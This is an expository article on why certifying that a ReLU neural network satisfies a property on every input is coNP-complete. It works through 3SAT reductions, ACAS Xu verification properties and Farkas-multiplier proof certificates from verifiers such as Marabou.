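# The computational hardness of certifying that a neural network satisfies a property on every input

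## What does it mean to certify a neural network on every input?

Neural network verification is a branch of computer science that tries to prove facts about trained neural networks. A neural network is a mathematical function with many numbers, called weights, that training adjusts to fit a set of examples. Certifying a network means proving that it follows a stated rule on every allowed input. The rule might be that an image classifier gives the same answer when every pixel changes by a tiny amount, or that a collision-avoidance network never reports a clear path while another aircraft is close and directly ahead.

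The main theoretical result is that certification is coNP-complete for networks that use the ReLU, a simple and very common component. Roughly, this means nobody knows an algorithm that is fast on every instance, and most computer scientists expect that none exists.

### ReLU networks

A feedforward network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer takes the numbers from the layer before, forms weighted sums of them, adds a constant to each sum and applies a fixed function to the results. In a ReLU network that function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. With n hidden layers and an input vector x, the whole computation is:

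h₀ = x

hₖ = ReLU(Wₖhₖ₋₁ + bₖ) for k = 1, …, n

N(x) = Wₙ₊₁hₙ + bₙ₊₁

The matrices Wₖ hold the weights and the vectors bₖ hold the constants, or biases. Complexity theorists assume that the weights and biases are rational numbers, so that a network's description has a finite size in bits.

Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, a set of lecture notes, gives an example small enough to work by hand. It has two inputs, three hidden units and one output, and all its biases are zero:

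u = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), v = ReLU(x₂), w = ReLU(−x₂), y = u + v − w

For the input (3, 1), the hidden values are u = 2, v = 1 and w = 0, so y = 3. For (−2, −1), they are u = 0, v = 0 and w = 1, so y = −1. In both cases the output is the larger of the two coordinates. This holds for every input because v − w always equals x₂, so y = max(x₁ − x₂, 0) + x₂ = max(x₁, x₂).

A unit is active when its weighted sum is positive and inactive otherwise. An input's activation pattern is the list of which units are active and which are inactive. Within one pattern the network is a linear function. Here y equals x₁ wherever u is active and x₂ wherever it is not. A ReLU network is therefore made up of linear pieces, and the difficulty is how many there can be, since 300 hidden units allow up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Bollig's notes also contain a network with the same layout but with weights such as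 0.33 and −0.1, and it is far from obvious what that network computes. Trained networks are like this second one but much larger.

### Universal properties and violating inputs

To prove that a neural network N satisfies a property, we must first state the property mathematically, as an input region and an output rule. The input region is the set of inputs that the property covers, usually a box or another set defined by linear inequalities. The output rule is a condition on the outputs, also usually a few linear inequalities. The property is universal, meaning that N(x) must satisfy the output rule for every x in the region. A violating input, or counterexample, is a point in the region whose output breaks the rule.

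The maximum network above satisfies the property "the output is at most 1" on the square where both inputs lie between 0 and 1. It does not satisfy "the output is at most 0.9" on that square, because (0.95, 0.2) is a violating input, with u = 0.75, v = 0.2, w = 0 and y = 0.95.

Much of what people want from a network does not fit this form. Bollig points out that nobody can write down exactly which pictures show a dog, and that anyone who could would probably not need the network. Researchers therefore work with narrower properties that they can state exactly, and the standard one is local robustness. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) defines a network as δ-locally robust at an input x if it assigns the same label to every x′ whose coordinates each lie within δ of the corresponding coordinate of x. For an image classifier, x is a particular photograph, and the region is the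 box of all images whose pixels each differ from it by at most δ. Local robustness at x does not require the label to be correct, and it does not imply the same robustness at any other photograph.

### A concrete case: ACAS Xu

The networks that verification researchers have studied most come from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers stored its advice in a lookup table of more than two gigabytes, which is a lot for certified avionics hardware. An early prototype replaced the table with 45 small ReLU networks that together take up less than three megabytes. Each network covers one combination of previous advisory and time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Its five inputs are the distance to the intruding aircraft, the angle to it, its relative heading and the speeds of the two aircraft. It has six hidden layers of 50 ReLUs each, 300 in all,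 and five outputs, which are scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak or strong turns to the left or right. The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score.

Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks, one of which concerns an intruder straight ahead and closing. Its input region contains distances from 1,500 to 1,800 feet, angles within 0.06 radians of dead ahead, relative headings of at least 3.10 radians (almost exactly opposite), and speeds of at least 980 feet per second for the aircraft itself and 960 for the intruder. The output rule is that "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score. Reluplex, the verifier their paper introduced, proved this for all 42 networks they tried it on. Another property failed. It required one network to advise either "clear of conflict" or "weak left" when the vertical separation was large and the previous advice was "weak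 left", but Reluplex found an input where the network gave neither. The researchers also tested local robustness at five arbitrary points. At one of them, they found a violating input for δ = 0.05 and proved that none exists for δ = 0.025.

Such a proof covers only the stated property. In *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026) compared five of the networks with the original tables, point by point. The networks agreed with the tables on 92 to 99 per cent of states where the advice was "clear of conflict", but on only 57 to 70 per cent of states where the tables called for a turn. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) examined whether aircraft that follow the advice over time avoid each other, which most earlier work had left out. They found the system unsafe even when they assumed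 perfect sensors, instant obedience and an intruder that flies straight.

### Testing, soundness and completeness

Before anyone tried to prove properties of the ACAS Xu networks, engineers had checked the collision-avoidance system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues considered this insufficient for the networks, and a small construction shows why. Suppose a tester has tried finitely many inputs to a network with one input, and the output was zero each time. Choose an interval from a to a + 2w that contains none of the tested points, and consider the network

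N(x) = [ReLU(x − a) − 2·ReLU(x − a − w) + ReLU(x − a − 2w)] / w

A network's output can be zero everywhere except in an interval between two neighboring test inputs, where it rises to 1. This network gives the same test results as one whose output is always zero, so the tests cannot establish whether the output stays below 1/2. Testing more closely spaced inputs doesn't solve the problem, because a narrower spike can still fit between them. A limit on how steeply the output can rise would rule out the spike, but that limit is itself a property of the network on every input and must also be proved. Random tests can support the claim that violations are rare among inputs of the kind tested, which is weaker than the claim that there are none.

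A digital computer represents only finitely many numbers, so a tester could in principle try every input. But five 32-bit inputs have 2¹⁶⁰ combinations, about 1.5 × 10⁴⁸, which is too many to try in practice.

Verification tools check whole regions of inputs instead. A verifier is sound if it never certifies an unsafe network as safe. A complete verifier is also sound and, given enough time, always produces either a proof or an input that violates the property. An incomplete verifier is sound and usually fast, but it may return "unknown".

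The maximum network shows the difference. Let the property be that the output stays at or below 1.5 on the unit square. A fast method bounds each hidden unit separately and finds that u and v each lie between 0 and 1 and w is 0. Adding these up gives an output of at most 2, which is true but too weak to prove the property, so the method returns "unknown". The bound is loose because u can reach 1 only when x₂ = 0, while v can reach 1 only when x₂ = 1. A complete method can split the problem on u. If u is active the output is x₁, and if u is inactive the output is x₂, and neither exceeds 1. This requires checking two cases instead of one, and every further unit that can be active or inactive may double the number of cases.

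Soundness usually refers to exact arithmetic. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026), which specifies a standard language for such properties, warns that solvers often treat networks as functions on real numbers, although the deployed networks run in floating point, which rounds at each step. Katz and colleagues conceded that rounding inside Reluplex meant its soundness was not guaranteed. The complexity theorems concern exact arithmetic.

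### Reachability and certification

Complexity theory deals with decision problems, which are families of yes-or-no questions. Two are relevant here, reachability and certification, and each question in either family specifies a network, an input region and a set of forbidden outputs. Reachability is the problem of deciding whether any input in the region produces a forbidden output, and certification is the problem of deciding whether none does.

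*Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2021) gives the usual formal version of reachability, in which linear inequalities with rational coefficients describe the input set and the output set. In the annual competition for practical verification tools, a specification likewise describes a counterexample, and a tool proves the property by showing that none exists (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). Checking local robustness takes one reachability question for each other label, which asks whether any input in the box gives that label a winning score.

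An algorithm for either problem also solves the other, with its "yes" and "no" answers swapped. The problems differ in which answer is easy to check, and the standard complexity classes distinguish problems on that basis.

### P, NP, coNP and 3SAT

A problem is in P if some algorithm solves every instance of length n in a number of steps polynomial in n, such as n² or n³. Linear programming, the problem of satisfying a list of linear inequalities or optimising a linear quantity subject to them, is in P. An algorithm that needs 2ⁿ steps is not polynomial and becomes impractical even for modest n.

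A problem is in NP if every "yes" instance has a short certificate, meaning data that lets a checker confirm the answer in polynomial time. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) gives the example of Sudoku, where a solution may take a long time to find but only seconds to check. A problem is in coNP if every "no" instance has a short certificate.

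The textbook example is 3SAT. An instance is a logical formula made of clauses, each of which joins three variables or negated variables with "or", while "and" joins the clauses. Bollig uses this one:

(X₁ or X₂ or X₃) and (not X₁ or X₂ or not X₃) and (not X₂ or X₃ or X₄)

The question is whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes the whole formula true. Setting X₂ and X₃ to true and the other two to false works here, because each clause then contains at least one true entry, which anybody can check quickly. Setting X₁ and X₃ to true and X₂ to false makes the second clause false. The number of possible assignments grows from 16 with four variables to 2³⁰⁰ with 300.

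The opposite question is whether a formula has no satisfying assignment. This problem is in coNP because a single satisfying assignment is a short proof that the answer is no. The obvious proof that the answer is yes is a table listing every assignment and a clause it breaks, but nobody could write down that table for 300 variables. Some formulas have much shorter proofs, but no known method gives a short proof for every formula.

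Theorists use reductions to compare how hard problems are. A reduction from problem A to problem B is a fast translation of every instance of A into an instance of B with the same answer. If one exists, a fast algorithm for B yields a fast algorithm for A, so B is at least as hard as A. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. The terms coNP-hard and coNP-complete are defined the same way for coNP. Since 3SAT is NP-complete, a reduction from 3SAT to a new problem shows that the new problem is NP-hard. Under the usual assumptions, this rules out an algorithm that is fast on every instance, but it is a worst-case result and doesn't determine how hard any particular network is to certify.

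In these terms, reachability for ReLU networks is NP-complete and certification is coNP-complete. The literature often blurs the two. Katz and colleagues write in their introduction that verifying even simple properties is NP-complete, but the claim in their appendix is about whether a satisfying input exists, which is reachability. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) also calls robustness verification NP-complete. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) defines the problem as deciding whether a network maps a whole region P into a set Q, and so calls it coNP-hard. The loose wording matters little for running time, but it obscures the fact that a violating input is a short certificate of failure, while safety has no equally obvious one.

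Calling these problems "hard" relies on two unproved assumptions. The first, P ≠ NP, is that some problems with easily checked solutions have no polynomial-time algorithm. If it were false, both reachability and certification would have one. The second, NP ≠ coNP, is that some problems have short certificates for every "yes" answer but not for every "no" answer. This assumption is stronger because if P equalled NP, coNP would equal them both, so a proof of NP ≠ coNP would also prove P ≠ NP. It is not known whether P ≠ NP implies NP ≠ coNP.

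Both questions were still open at the end of November 2026. The computer scientist Aaronson recounts in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that on 23 November Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP that theorists had regarded as a warm-up for it since the late 1970s. Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, Basu and Sabin report, and even a proof that P = NP would not necessarily come with an algorithm fast enough to use.

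## Why is finding a violating input NP-complete?

Proving that reachability for ReLU networks is NP-complete requires showing that the problem is in NP and reducing a known NP-complete problem to it. Katz and colleagues gave both arguments in 2017. In 2021, Sälzer and Lange found a gap in each and repaired it, though they saw no reason to doubt the result itself. A longer version of their paper, *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2022), extends the proof to all piecewise linear activation functions, whose graphs consist of finitely many straight pieces (two for ReLU).

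### Why the problem is in NP

Katz and colleagues used the violating input itself as the certificate. A checker runs the network on it and tests whether the input lies in the region and the output is forbidden. This takes few arithmetic operations, but the time for each operation depends on how many digits the numbers have. The certificate's length must therefore be polynomial in the length of the question, and the 2017 proof contains no argument that whenever a violating input exists, one that short exists too.

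Some problems can be stated briefly even though every solution takes exponentially many digits to write down. For example, the conditions x₁ = 2, x₂ = x₁², x₃ = x₂² and so on up to x₁₀₁ fit on a page or two, but x₁₀₁ has more than 2¹⁰⁰ binary digits. ReLU networks do not multiply variables together, which makes such growth unlikely, but a proof that the problem is in NP has to rule it out.

Sälzer and Lange avoided the difficulty by choosing a different certificate, the activation pattern. For a network with r ReLU units, this is a list of r bits, however many digits the violating input has. The checker uses the pattern to remove every ReLU from the problem. Suppose a unit has weighted sum z and output h = ReLU(z). If the pattern marks it as active, the checker writes

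z ≥ 0 and h = z

and if the pattern marks it as inactive, the checker writes

z ≤ 0 and h = 0

Both versions allow z = 0, but they give the same h there. These conditions, together with the inequalities for the input region and the forbidden outputs, form a linear program about as large as the network's description. Linear programming algorithms solve it in polynomial time.

For example, suppose we want to know whether the maximum network from the previous section gives an output of at least 0.95 for some input in the unit square. Its hidden units are u = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), v = ReLU(x₂) and w = ReLU(−x₂). Under the certificate "u active, v active, w inactive", the conditions become x₁ ≥ x₂ and x₂ ≥ 0, and the output becomes (x₁ − x₂) + x₂ = x₁. The linear program's constraints are therefore x₁ ≥ 0.95, x₁ ≥ x₂ and both coordinates between 0 and 1, and (0.95, 0.2) is one solution.

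The method never gives a wrong answer. Any violating input has some activation pattern, and the linear program for that pattern has the input as a solution. Conversely, a solution for any pattern contains an input that produces the forbidden output. A rule such as "at most 0.9" forbids outputs strictly above 0.9, but linear programs do not allow strict inequalities, so the checker can instead maximise the output and see whether the maximum exceeds 0.9.

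The 2022 paper also used this argument to fill the original gap. If a linear program with rational coefficients has an optimal solution, it has one of polynomial length, because some optimal solution satisfies enough of the inequalities as equations to determine every coordinate. Cramer's rule then gives each coordinate as a ratio of two determinants, and the number of digits in a determinant is polynomial in the size of the coefficients. So whenever a violating input exists, one of polynomial length exists too, and the certificate that Katz and colleagues proposed is valid. This certificate is convenient in practice because anyone can check it by running the network, without a linear programming solver.

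The problem stays in NP under several generalisations. For an activation function with more than two pieces, the certificate lists which piece each unit is on. According to Sälzer and Lange, the result therefore also holds for convolutional networks, the standard design for images, whose layers also consist of piecewise linear units. The output rule may also contain "or", in which case the certificate specifies which alternative holds. Local robustness of a ten-label classifier can then be posed as one question, whether any of the nine other labels wins somewhere in the box, instead of nine.

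Mixed-integer linear programming, in which some variables must be whole numbers, gives another proof of the same result. Each unit gets a variable restricted to 0 or 1 that indicates whether the unit is active, and large constants switch off the conditions for whichever case does not apply. This encoding requires known limits on every unit's weighted sum, and in general such limits exist only if the input region is bounded.

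### Few ReLU units make the problem easy

The same argument gives an algorithm that tries every activation pattern and solves one linear program for each. A network with r ReLU units has at most 2ʳ patterns, so the algorithm solves at most 2ʳ linear programs. If r is bounded by a constant, the total time is polynomial in the network's size s. For example, a network with ten ReLU units needs at most 1,024 linear programs, however many inputs it has. With no ReLU units, one linear program is enough, as Bollig points out. The time is still polynomial if r grows logarithmically with s, since 2ʳ = sᶜ when r = c·log₂ s.

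Sälzer and Lange conclude that the problem is hard because of the number of piecewise linear units. Checking every combination of active and inactive units in an ACAS Xu network, which has 300 ReLUs, could require 2³⁰⁰ linear programs, far too many to solve. A verifier can avoid trying both cases for any unit it has already shown to be active, or inactive, on the whole region. Limits on depth, width or the number of inputs have more complicated effects on the hardness.

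### Turning a formula into a network

The other half of the proof is a reduction from 3SAT. It translates each formula into a network and an output rule, so that some input satisfies the rule exactly when some assignment satisfies the formula. The translation uses small pieces of network called gadgets, one for each logical operation. For the moment, suppose that every input is either 1, for true, or 0, for false. The gadgets for "not", "or" and "and" are:

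not(x) = 1 − x

or(p, q, s) = 1 − ReLU(1 − p − q − s)

and(c₁, …, cₘ) = c₁ + … + cₘ

The "or" gadget outputs 0 when all three of its inputs are 0, since 1 − ReLU(1) = 0. If at least one input is 1, the expression inside the ReLU is zero or negative, so the gadget outputs 1. The "and" gadget adds the results for the m clauses, and the output rule requires the total to be m.

The formula from the previous section was

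(X₁ or X₂ or X₃) and (not X₁ or X₂ or not X₃) and (not X₂ or X₃ or X₄)

and its network computes

y = or(x₁, x₂, x₃) + or(1 − x₁, x₂, 1 − x₃) + or(1 − x₂, x₃, x₄)

with the output rule y = 3. The satisfying assignment, with X₂ and X₃ true and the other two false, becomes the input (0, 1, 1, 0). Each "or" gadget then outputs 1, and y = 3. The input (1, 0, 1, 0) breaks the second clause, so the three gadgets output 1, 0 and 1, and y = 2.

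The ReLU in the "or" gadget limits each clause's contribution to 1. If the network counted the true entries in each clause instead, the input (1, 0, 1, 0) would score 2, 0 and 2, for a total of 4. The surplus from the first and third clauses would hide the failure of the second.

### Forcing the inputs to be 0 or 1

A real network also accepts every number between 0 and 1, which breaks the construction. If every input is 1/2, then every variable and its negation equal 1/2, so each "or" gadget receives a sum of 3/2 and outputs 1. The total is then m for every formula, including formulas that no assignment satisfies.

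An input region cannot exclude these values. A list of linear inequalities always describes a convex set, so if it contains 0 and 1 it also contains everything in between. The network itself has to detect inputs that are neither 0 nor 1. For this purpose Katz and colleagues attached a further gadget to each input, with a small constant ε:

max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε)

They required the gadget's output to lie between 0 and ε, and stated incorrectly that for x in [0, 1] this happens only if x is within ε of 0 or 1. At x = 2ε, with ε below 1/3, both terms are zero, which is in the permitted range. For ε = 0.1, the output falls from 0.1 at x = 0 to zero at x = 0.1, stays at zero until x = 0.9, and climbs back to 0.1 at x = 1. It is always between 0 and 0.1, so the condition excludes no x in [0, 1]. Sälzer and Lange observe that the same is true for every ε up to 1/2. The input with every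 coordinate equal to 1/2 still passes, so the original translation turns every formula, even a contradictory one, into a reachability question with the answer "yes".

Their replacement is

bool(x) = max(0, 1/2 − x) + max(0, x − 1/2) − 1/2

bool(x) equals −x when x is below 1/2 and x − 1 otherwise, so it is zero only at x = 0 and x = 1. Requiring bool(xᵢ) = 0 for every input therefore forces each xᵢ to be exactly 0 or 1, representing false or true, without a tolerance ε or any restriction on the input region.

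Katz and colleagues published their own repair in an extended version of their paper while Sälzer and Lange's paper was in press. The repair only requires the old gadget's output to be at least ε/2, which restricts x to within ε/2 of 0 or 1. According to Sälzer and Lange, the extended version still lacked the bound on the length of a violating input.

A separate 2018 proof by Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska had a related problem. It treated numbers as true or false according to their sign, but the signs of two numbers don't always determine the sign of their sum. For example, −3 and −1 are both negative, but adding 2 gives −1 in the first case and +1 in the second.

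With the repaired gadget, the reduction is correct. A formula with n variables and m clauses gives a network with 2n ReLUs in the "bool" gadgets and m in the "or" gadgets, so the translation is fast. Some of the network's units compute weighted sums without a ReLU, but two ReLU units can replace each of these, because any number z equals ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z). Reachability is therefore NP-hard, and since it is also in NP, it is NP-complete.

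### A version with one hidden layer

Sälzer and Lange also compress the whole construction into one hidden layer and one output. For inputs in the box [0, 1]ⁿ, the network computes

y(x) = Σᵢ [max(0, 1/2 − xᵢ) + max(0, xᵢ − 1/2)] − Σⱼ max(0, 1 − sⱼ(x))

The first sum runs over the n variables, and the second runs over the m clauses. In the second sum, sⱼ(x) is the total of the three entries in clause j, where a variable contributes xᵢ and a negated variable contributes 1 − xᵢ.

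Each variable contributes its distance from 1/2, which is at most 1/2 and reaches 1/2 only at 0 and 1, so the first sum is at most n/2. The second sum only subtracts, and each clause subtracts nothing exactly when its entries add up to at least 1. So y is at most n/2, and it equals n/2 exactly when every coordinate is 0 or 1 and every clause contains a true entry. The output therefore reaches n/2 somewhere in the box exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

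For the formula with four variables and three clauses, this network has 2 × 4 + 3 = 11 ReLUs, and the target is 2. The input (0, 1, 1, 0) gives y = 2. At (1, 0, 1, 0), the unsatisfied clause subtracts 1, so y = 1. At the centre of the box, y = 0.

The maximum of y is exactly n/2 if the formula is satisfiable and at most n/2 − 1/3 if it is not, so the difficulty does not come from telling apart two almost equal numbers. To prove the bound for an unsatisfiable formula, we take any input in the box and round each coordinate to 0 or 1, whichever is nearer. If rounding moves coordinate i by a distance dᵢ, the first sum at the original input is n/2 − (d₁ + … + dₙ). The rounded input breaks some clause, and before rounding, each entry of that clause was equal to the distance its variable moved. The clause therefore subtracts at least 1 minus the sum of its three distances. Together with the d₁ +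 … + dₙ missing from the first sum, this puts y at least 1 below n/2 when the three entries belong to different variables, and at least 1/3 below when the clause repeats a variable.

### The contradiction "X and not X"

The smallest interesting case has one variable and the contradictory formula "X and not X". To fit the format of 3SAT, write it as (X or X or X) and (not X or not X or not X). The entries of the first clause add up to 3x and those of the second to 3(1 − x), so the network is

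y(x) = max(0, 1/2 − x) + max(0, x − 1/2) − max(0, 1 − 3x) − max(0, 3x − 2)

Call its four ReLU units a, b, c and d, in this order. Since n = 1, the universal property to check is "y stays below 1/2 for every x from 0 to 1". Four units have 16 activation patterns, and four of these patterns cover the whole interval:

| Values of x | Active units | y(x) | y at the two ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/3 | a, c | 2x − 1/2 | −1/2 and 1/6 |
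| 1/3 to 1/2 | a | 1/2 − x | 1/6 and 0 |
| 1/2 to 2/3 | b | x − 1/2 | 0 and 1/6 |
| 2/3 to 1 | b, d | 3/2 − 2x | 1/6 and −1/2 |

Of the other 12 patterns, ten have contradictory conditions and two allow only the point x = 1/2, where y = 0. For example, a pattern with c and d both active requires x to be at most 1/3 and at least 2/3. Since y is linear on each piece, its largest value there is at one of the ends. The maximum over the whole interval is therefore 1/6, at x = 1/3 and x = 2/3, and the property holds. The gap of 1/3 from the general calculation is exact in this case, because 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6.

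Now remove the clause "not X", and with it the last term:

y(x) = max(0, 1/2 − x) + max(0, x − 1/2) − max(0, 1 − 3x)

Setting X to true satisfies the remaining formula. At x = 1 the units are a = 0, b = 1/2 and c = 0, so y = 1/2 and the property fails. The input x = 1 is a certificate of the failure. The activation pattern "b active, a and c inactive" is another certificate, because its linear program has the constraints 1/2 ≤ x ≤ 1 and x − 1/2 ≥ 1/2, and their only solution is x = 1.

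The two networks differ by a single hidden unit, and graphing them shows which one is safe. With 300 variables, the same construction gives a function on a 300-dimensional box with 2³⁰⁰ corners. The first sum equals its maximum of 150 at every corner, so it can't be used to choose which corner to try. Only the clauses distinguish the corners, and finding a corner where no clause subtracts anything is the 3SAT problem.

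### Local robustness is covered too

The input region in this reduction is also of the kind used in robustness questions. The box [0, 1]ⁿ is the ball of radius 1/2 around (1/2, …, 1/2) in the maximum norm, which measures the distance between two points by their largest coordinate difference. Katz and colleagues used the same norm to define local robustness.

The network becomes a classifier with two labels if the first label's score is y(x) and the second's is the constant n/2 − 1/6, which lies halfway across the gap. At the centre of the ball y is 0, so the classifier outputs the second label. It outputs the first label somewhere in the ball exactly when the formula is satisfiable, so deciding whether it is locally robust at the centre with δ = 1/2 is the same as deciding whether the formula is unsatisfiable. In the one-variable example the constant is 1/3. The output of the network for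 "X and not X" never exceeds 1/6, so the classifier is robust. Without the last clause, the label changes at x = 1.

Robustness questions usually concern tiny changes, and for an image with pixel values from 0 to 1, a change of 1/2 per pixel would be enormous. But replacing each xᵢ by 1/2 + (xᵢ − cᵢ)/(2δ) shrinks the box to a ball of radius δ around any chosen point c. This changes only the weights and biases of the first layer, which get larger as δ gets smaller. A small radius therefore does not make the worst case easier as long as the weights can grow to match.

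### Three weight values are enough

Reachability remains NP-hard with weights and biases other than the −1, 0, 1/2 and 1 used in the original reduction. Sälzer and Lange show that, for any positive rational numbers c and d, the problem is NP-hard even for networks whose weights and biases all come from the set {−c, 0, d}.

The proof replaces the V-shaped gadget with

disc(x) = d − c·ReLU(−cx) − c·ReLU(dx)

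which is zero only at x = 1/c and x = −d/c². These two numbers take over the roles of true and false. If c = d = 1, for instance, the gadget computes 1 − |x|, with 1 for true and −1 for false. Each variable also gets a second input for its negation, and a further gadget checks that the two inputs are opposite. The resulting networks have eight layers however long the formula is. If the two nonzero values have the same size, even the zero is unnecessary, although the input region then needs conditions that link several inputs. Rounding a network's weights to −1, 0 and 1, which saves memory, therefore does not remove the worst-case hardness.

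Sälzer and Lange prove that the problem remains NP-hard even when every ReLU unit has at most one input with a nonzero weight, provided that the network may also contain plain weighted sums. The hardness comes from the V-shaped "bool" gadgets, which force each variable to be 0 or 1 and contain the only ReLUs in the construction. The clauses need no ReLUs because the network outputs the sum of each clause's entries, and the output rule requires every sum to be at least 1.

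Sälzer and Lange argue that practical networks easily meet these requirements on weights and structure. This is true of the weights, since almost any trained network has both a negative and a positive one. But the hard instances also depend on which units are connected, and the reduction chooses those connections to match a formula. The theorem does not establish how often training produces similar arrangements.

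### From violating inputs to certification

The one-hidden-layer network also shows that certification is coNP-hard. A formula has no satisfying assignment exactly when y(x) < n/2 for every x in [0, 1]ⁿ, and deciding whether a formula has no satisfying assignment is coNP-complete. Certification is also in coNP, because a violating input of polynomial length, or its activation pattern, is a short certificate for the answer "no". Certification of ReLU networks is therefore coNP-complete, even with one hidden layer and one output.

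Bollig proves a more general form of the result. It covers every property that fails exactly when some numbers satisfy a combination of linear conditions and network equations joined by "and" and "or". The property may involve several inputs or several networks. One example is that two networks give the same output on every input, which would let an engineer replace a large network with a smaller one. Another is the global robustness that Katz and colleagues defined, which requires any two inputs within δ of each other, anywhere in the input space, to give outputs within ε of each other. They check it by putting two copies of the network side by side, which doubles the number of ReLUs, and the search is no longer restricted to a small region. Both problems are still in coNP, but in 2017 Reluplex could prove global robustness only for small networks.

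## Why is a failure easier to certify than safety?

Anyone can check a violating input by running the network on it, but evidence that no such input exists has to cover every input in the region. The length of that evidence depends partly on today's tools, and how short it can be in general is an open question in complexity theory.

### Short proofs of safety would mean NP = coNP

Every unsafe ReLU network has a violating input of polynomial length. If every safe network also had a certificate of polynomial length that a checker could confirm in polynomial time, certification would be in NP. Because certification is coNP-complete, all of coNP would then lie inside NP. Swapping "yes" and "no" answers gives the opposite inclusion, so the two classes would be equal. Conversely, if NP = coNP, then certification is in NP and every safe network has a short certificate. Under the usual assumption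 that the classes differ, some safe networks have no short proof of safety in any format.

The length of the shortest proof, the difficulty of finding a proof, and the difficulty of checking it are separate. A proof of failure is short and easy to check, so only finding it is hard. A safe network always has a proof that lists its activation patterns and rules out each one, but with 300 ReLU units that list can have 2³⁰⁰ entries. A short proof might exist without anyone being able to find it. If NP equalled coNP but P did not equal NP, every safe network would have a short proof, but no fast algorithm would find them all.

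Many safe networks have short proofs of safety. For the one-hidden-layer networks that encode a formula with n variables, the property "y is at most n/2" has a one-line proof, whatever the formula. If the property also rules out y = n/2, a proof has to establish that the formula is unsatisfiable.

### A proof tree for "X and not X"

The network for the contradiction "X and not X" computes y = a + b − c − d for x between 0 and 1, where

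a = max(0, 1/2 − x), b = max(0, x − 1/2), c = max(0, 1 − 3x), d = max(0, 3x − 2)

The previous section listed the network's four linear pieces to prove the property that y stays below 1/2. Verification tools usually write such a proof as a tree instead. Each branching point splits the problem into two cases, and each leaf contains a proof that no input in its case violates the property.

Here one split is enough, at x = 1/2, where a switches off and b switches on. In the left half, a = 1/2 − x and b = 0. Unit c can be active or inactive there, but the proof does not need to settle which, because c is at least 1 − 3x and at least 0 in both cases. The leaf lists the constraints that a violating input would have to satisfy and gives each one a multiplier:

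| Constraint | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| y ≤ 1/2 − x − c − d | 1 |
| 1 − 3x ≤ c | 1/3 |
| 0 ≤ c | 2/3 |
| 0 ≤ d | 1 |
| 1/2 ≤ y | 1 |

A checker multiplies each constraint by its multiplier and adds the results. The left sides total y − x + 5/6 and the right sides total y − x + 1/2, so a violating input would imply 5/6 ≤ 1/2. The first four rows alone give y ≤ 1/6, which is the true maximum. The right half is a mirror image, with b = x − 1/2, a = 0 and the multiplier 1/3 on the constraint 3x − 2 ≤ d.

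The weights in the second column are Farkas multipliers. By Farkas' lemma, if a list of linear inequalities has no common solution, some non-negative multipliers combine them into an obvious contradiction, so every case that linear programming can rule out has a certificate like this one. *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks* (Gokavarapu, 2025) proves that a leaf with n variables needs at most n + 1 nonzero multipliers. The leaf above has four variables (x, c, d and y) and uses five multipliers. The multipliers are fractions, so the checker can work in exact arithmetic, and it needs no linear programming solver.

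Without the split, the proof narrowly fails. On the whole interval, the tightest linear upper bounds on the first two units are a ≤ (1 − x)/2 and b ≤ x/2. At x = 1/2 they allow a = b = 1/4 with c = d = 0, which makes y = 1/2. With the split, the proof checks two leaves instead of 16 activation patterns.

### Proofs from working verifiers

Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, added proofs of this kind to Marabou, a verifier that combines linear programming with case splits. As far as they knew, no earlier verifier could supply a proof for a "safe" answer. They wanted proofs because bugs and rounding errors in a verifier can produce a false "safe". On ACAS Xu, recording the proofs added 5.7 per cent to the running time on average, and checking a proof usually took considerably less time than verification.

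Marabou's proofs also contain lemmas, which are bounds on individual units that the verifier derives along the way. In the left half of the example, x ≤ 1/2 implies b = 0, and the leaf depends on this lemma. A verifier would also derive d = 0 there, because 3x − 2 is negative, but the proof uses only d ≥ 0, so it doesn't need this second lemma. Most lemmas in large proofs are unnecessary in this way. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that works backwards from the contradiction at each leaf and keeps only the lemmas it depends on. The method then drops more lemmas as long as the contradiction still holds without them. In the example, 5/6 ≤ 1/2 is false by 1/3, so the proof could also do without a lemma that contributed less than 1/3 to the sum.

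The table gives their average results on the queries that every variant of the method solved. A proof vector is one list of multipliers for a leaf or a lemma.

| Benchmark | ReLU units | Proof vectors before | After | Checking time before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 300 | 302,021 | 52,890 | 66 s | 8 s |
| Cersyve (control systems) | 65–198 | 163,592 | 51,284 | 14 s | 3 s |
| CORA (handwritten digits) | 1,750 | 49,202 | 8,820 | 1,633 s | 266 s |
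| SafeNLP (text) | 128 | 55,067 | 10,119 | 5.9 s | 1.0 s |
| Robot navigation | 32 | 25,550 | 8,017 | 0.32 s | 0.11 s |

These proofs are long, but they cover far fewer than 2³⁰⁰ cases. The averages make the method look somewhat better than it is, because they exclude queries that at least one variant failed to finish. Before minimisation, 57 of the 180 ACAS Xu queries ran out of memory at 16 gigabytes. Removing unused lemmas ended the memory failures and raised the number of safety proofs from 82 to 107, but 29 queries then hit the five-hour time limit.

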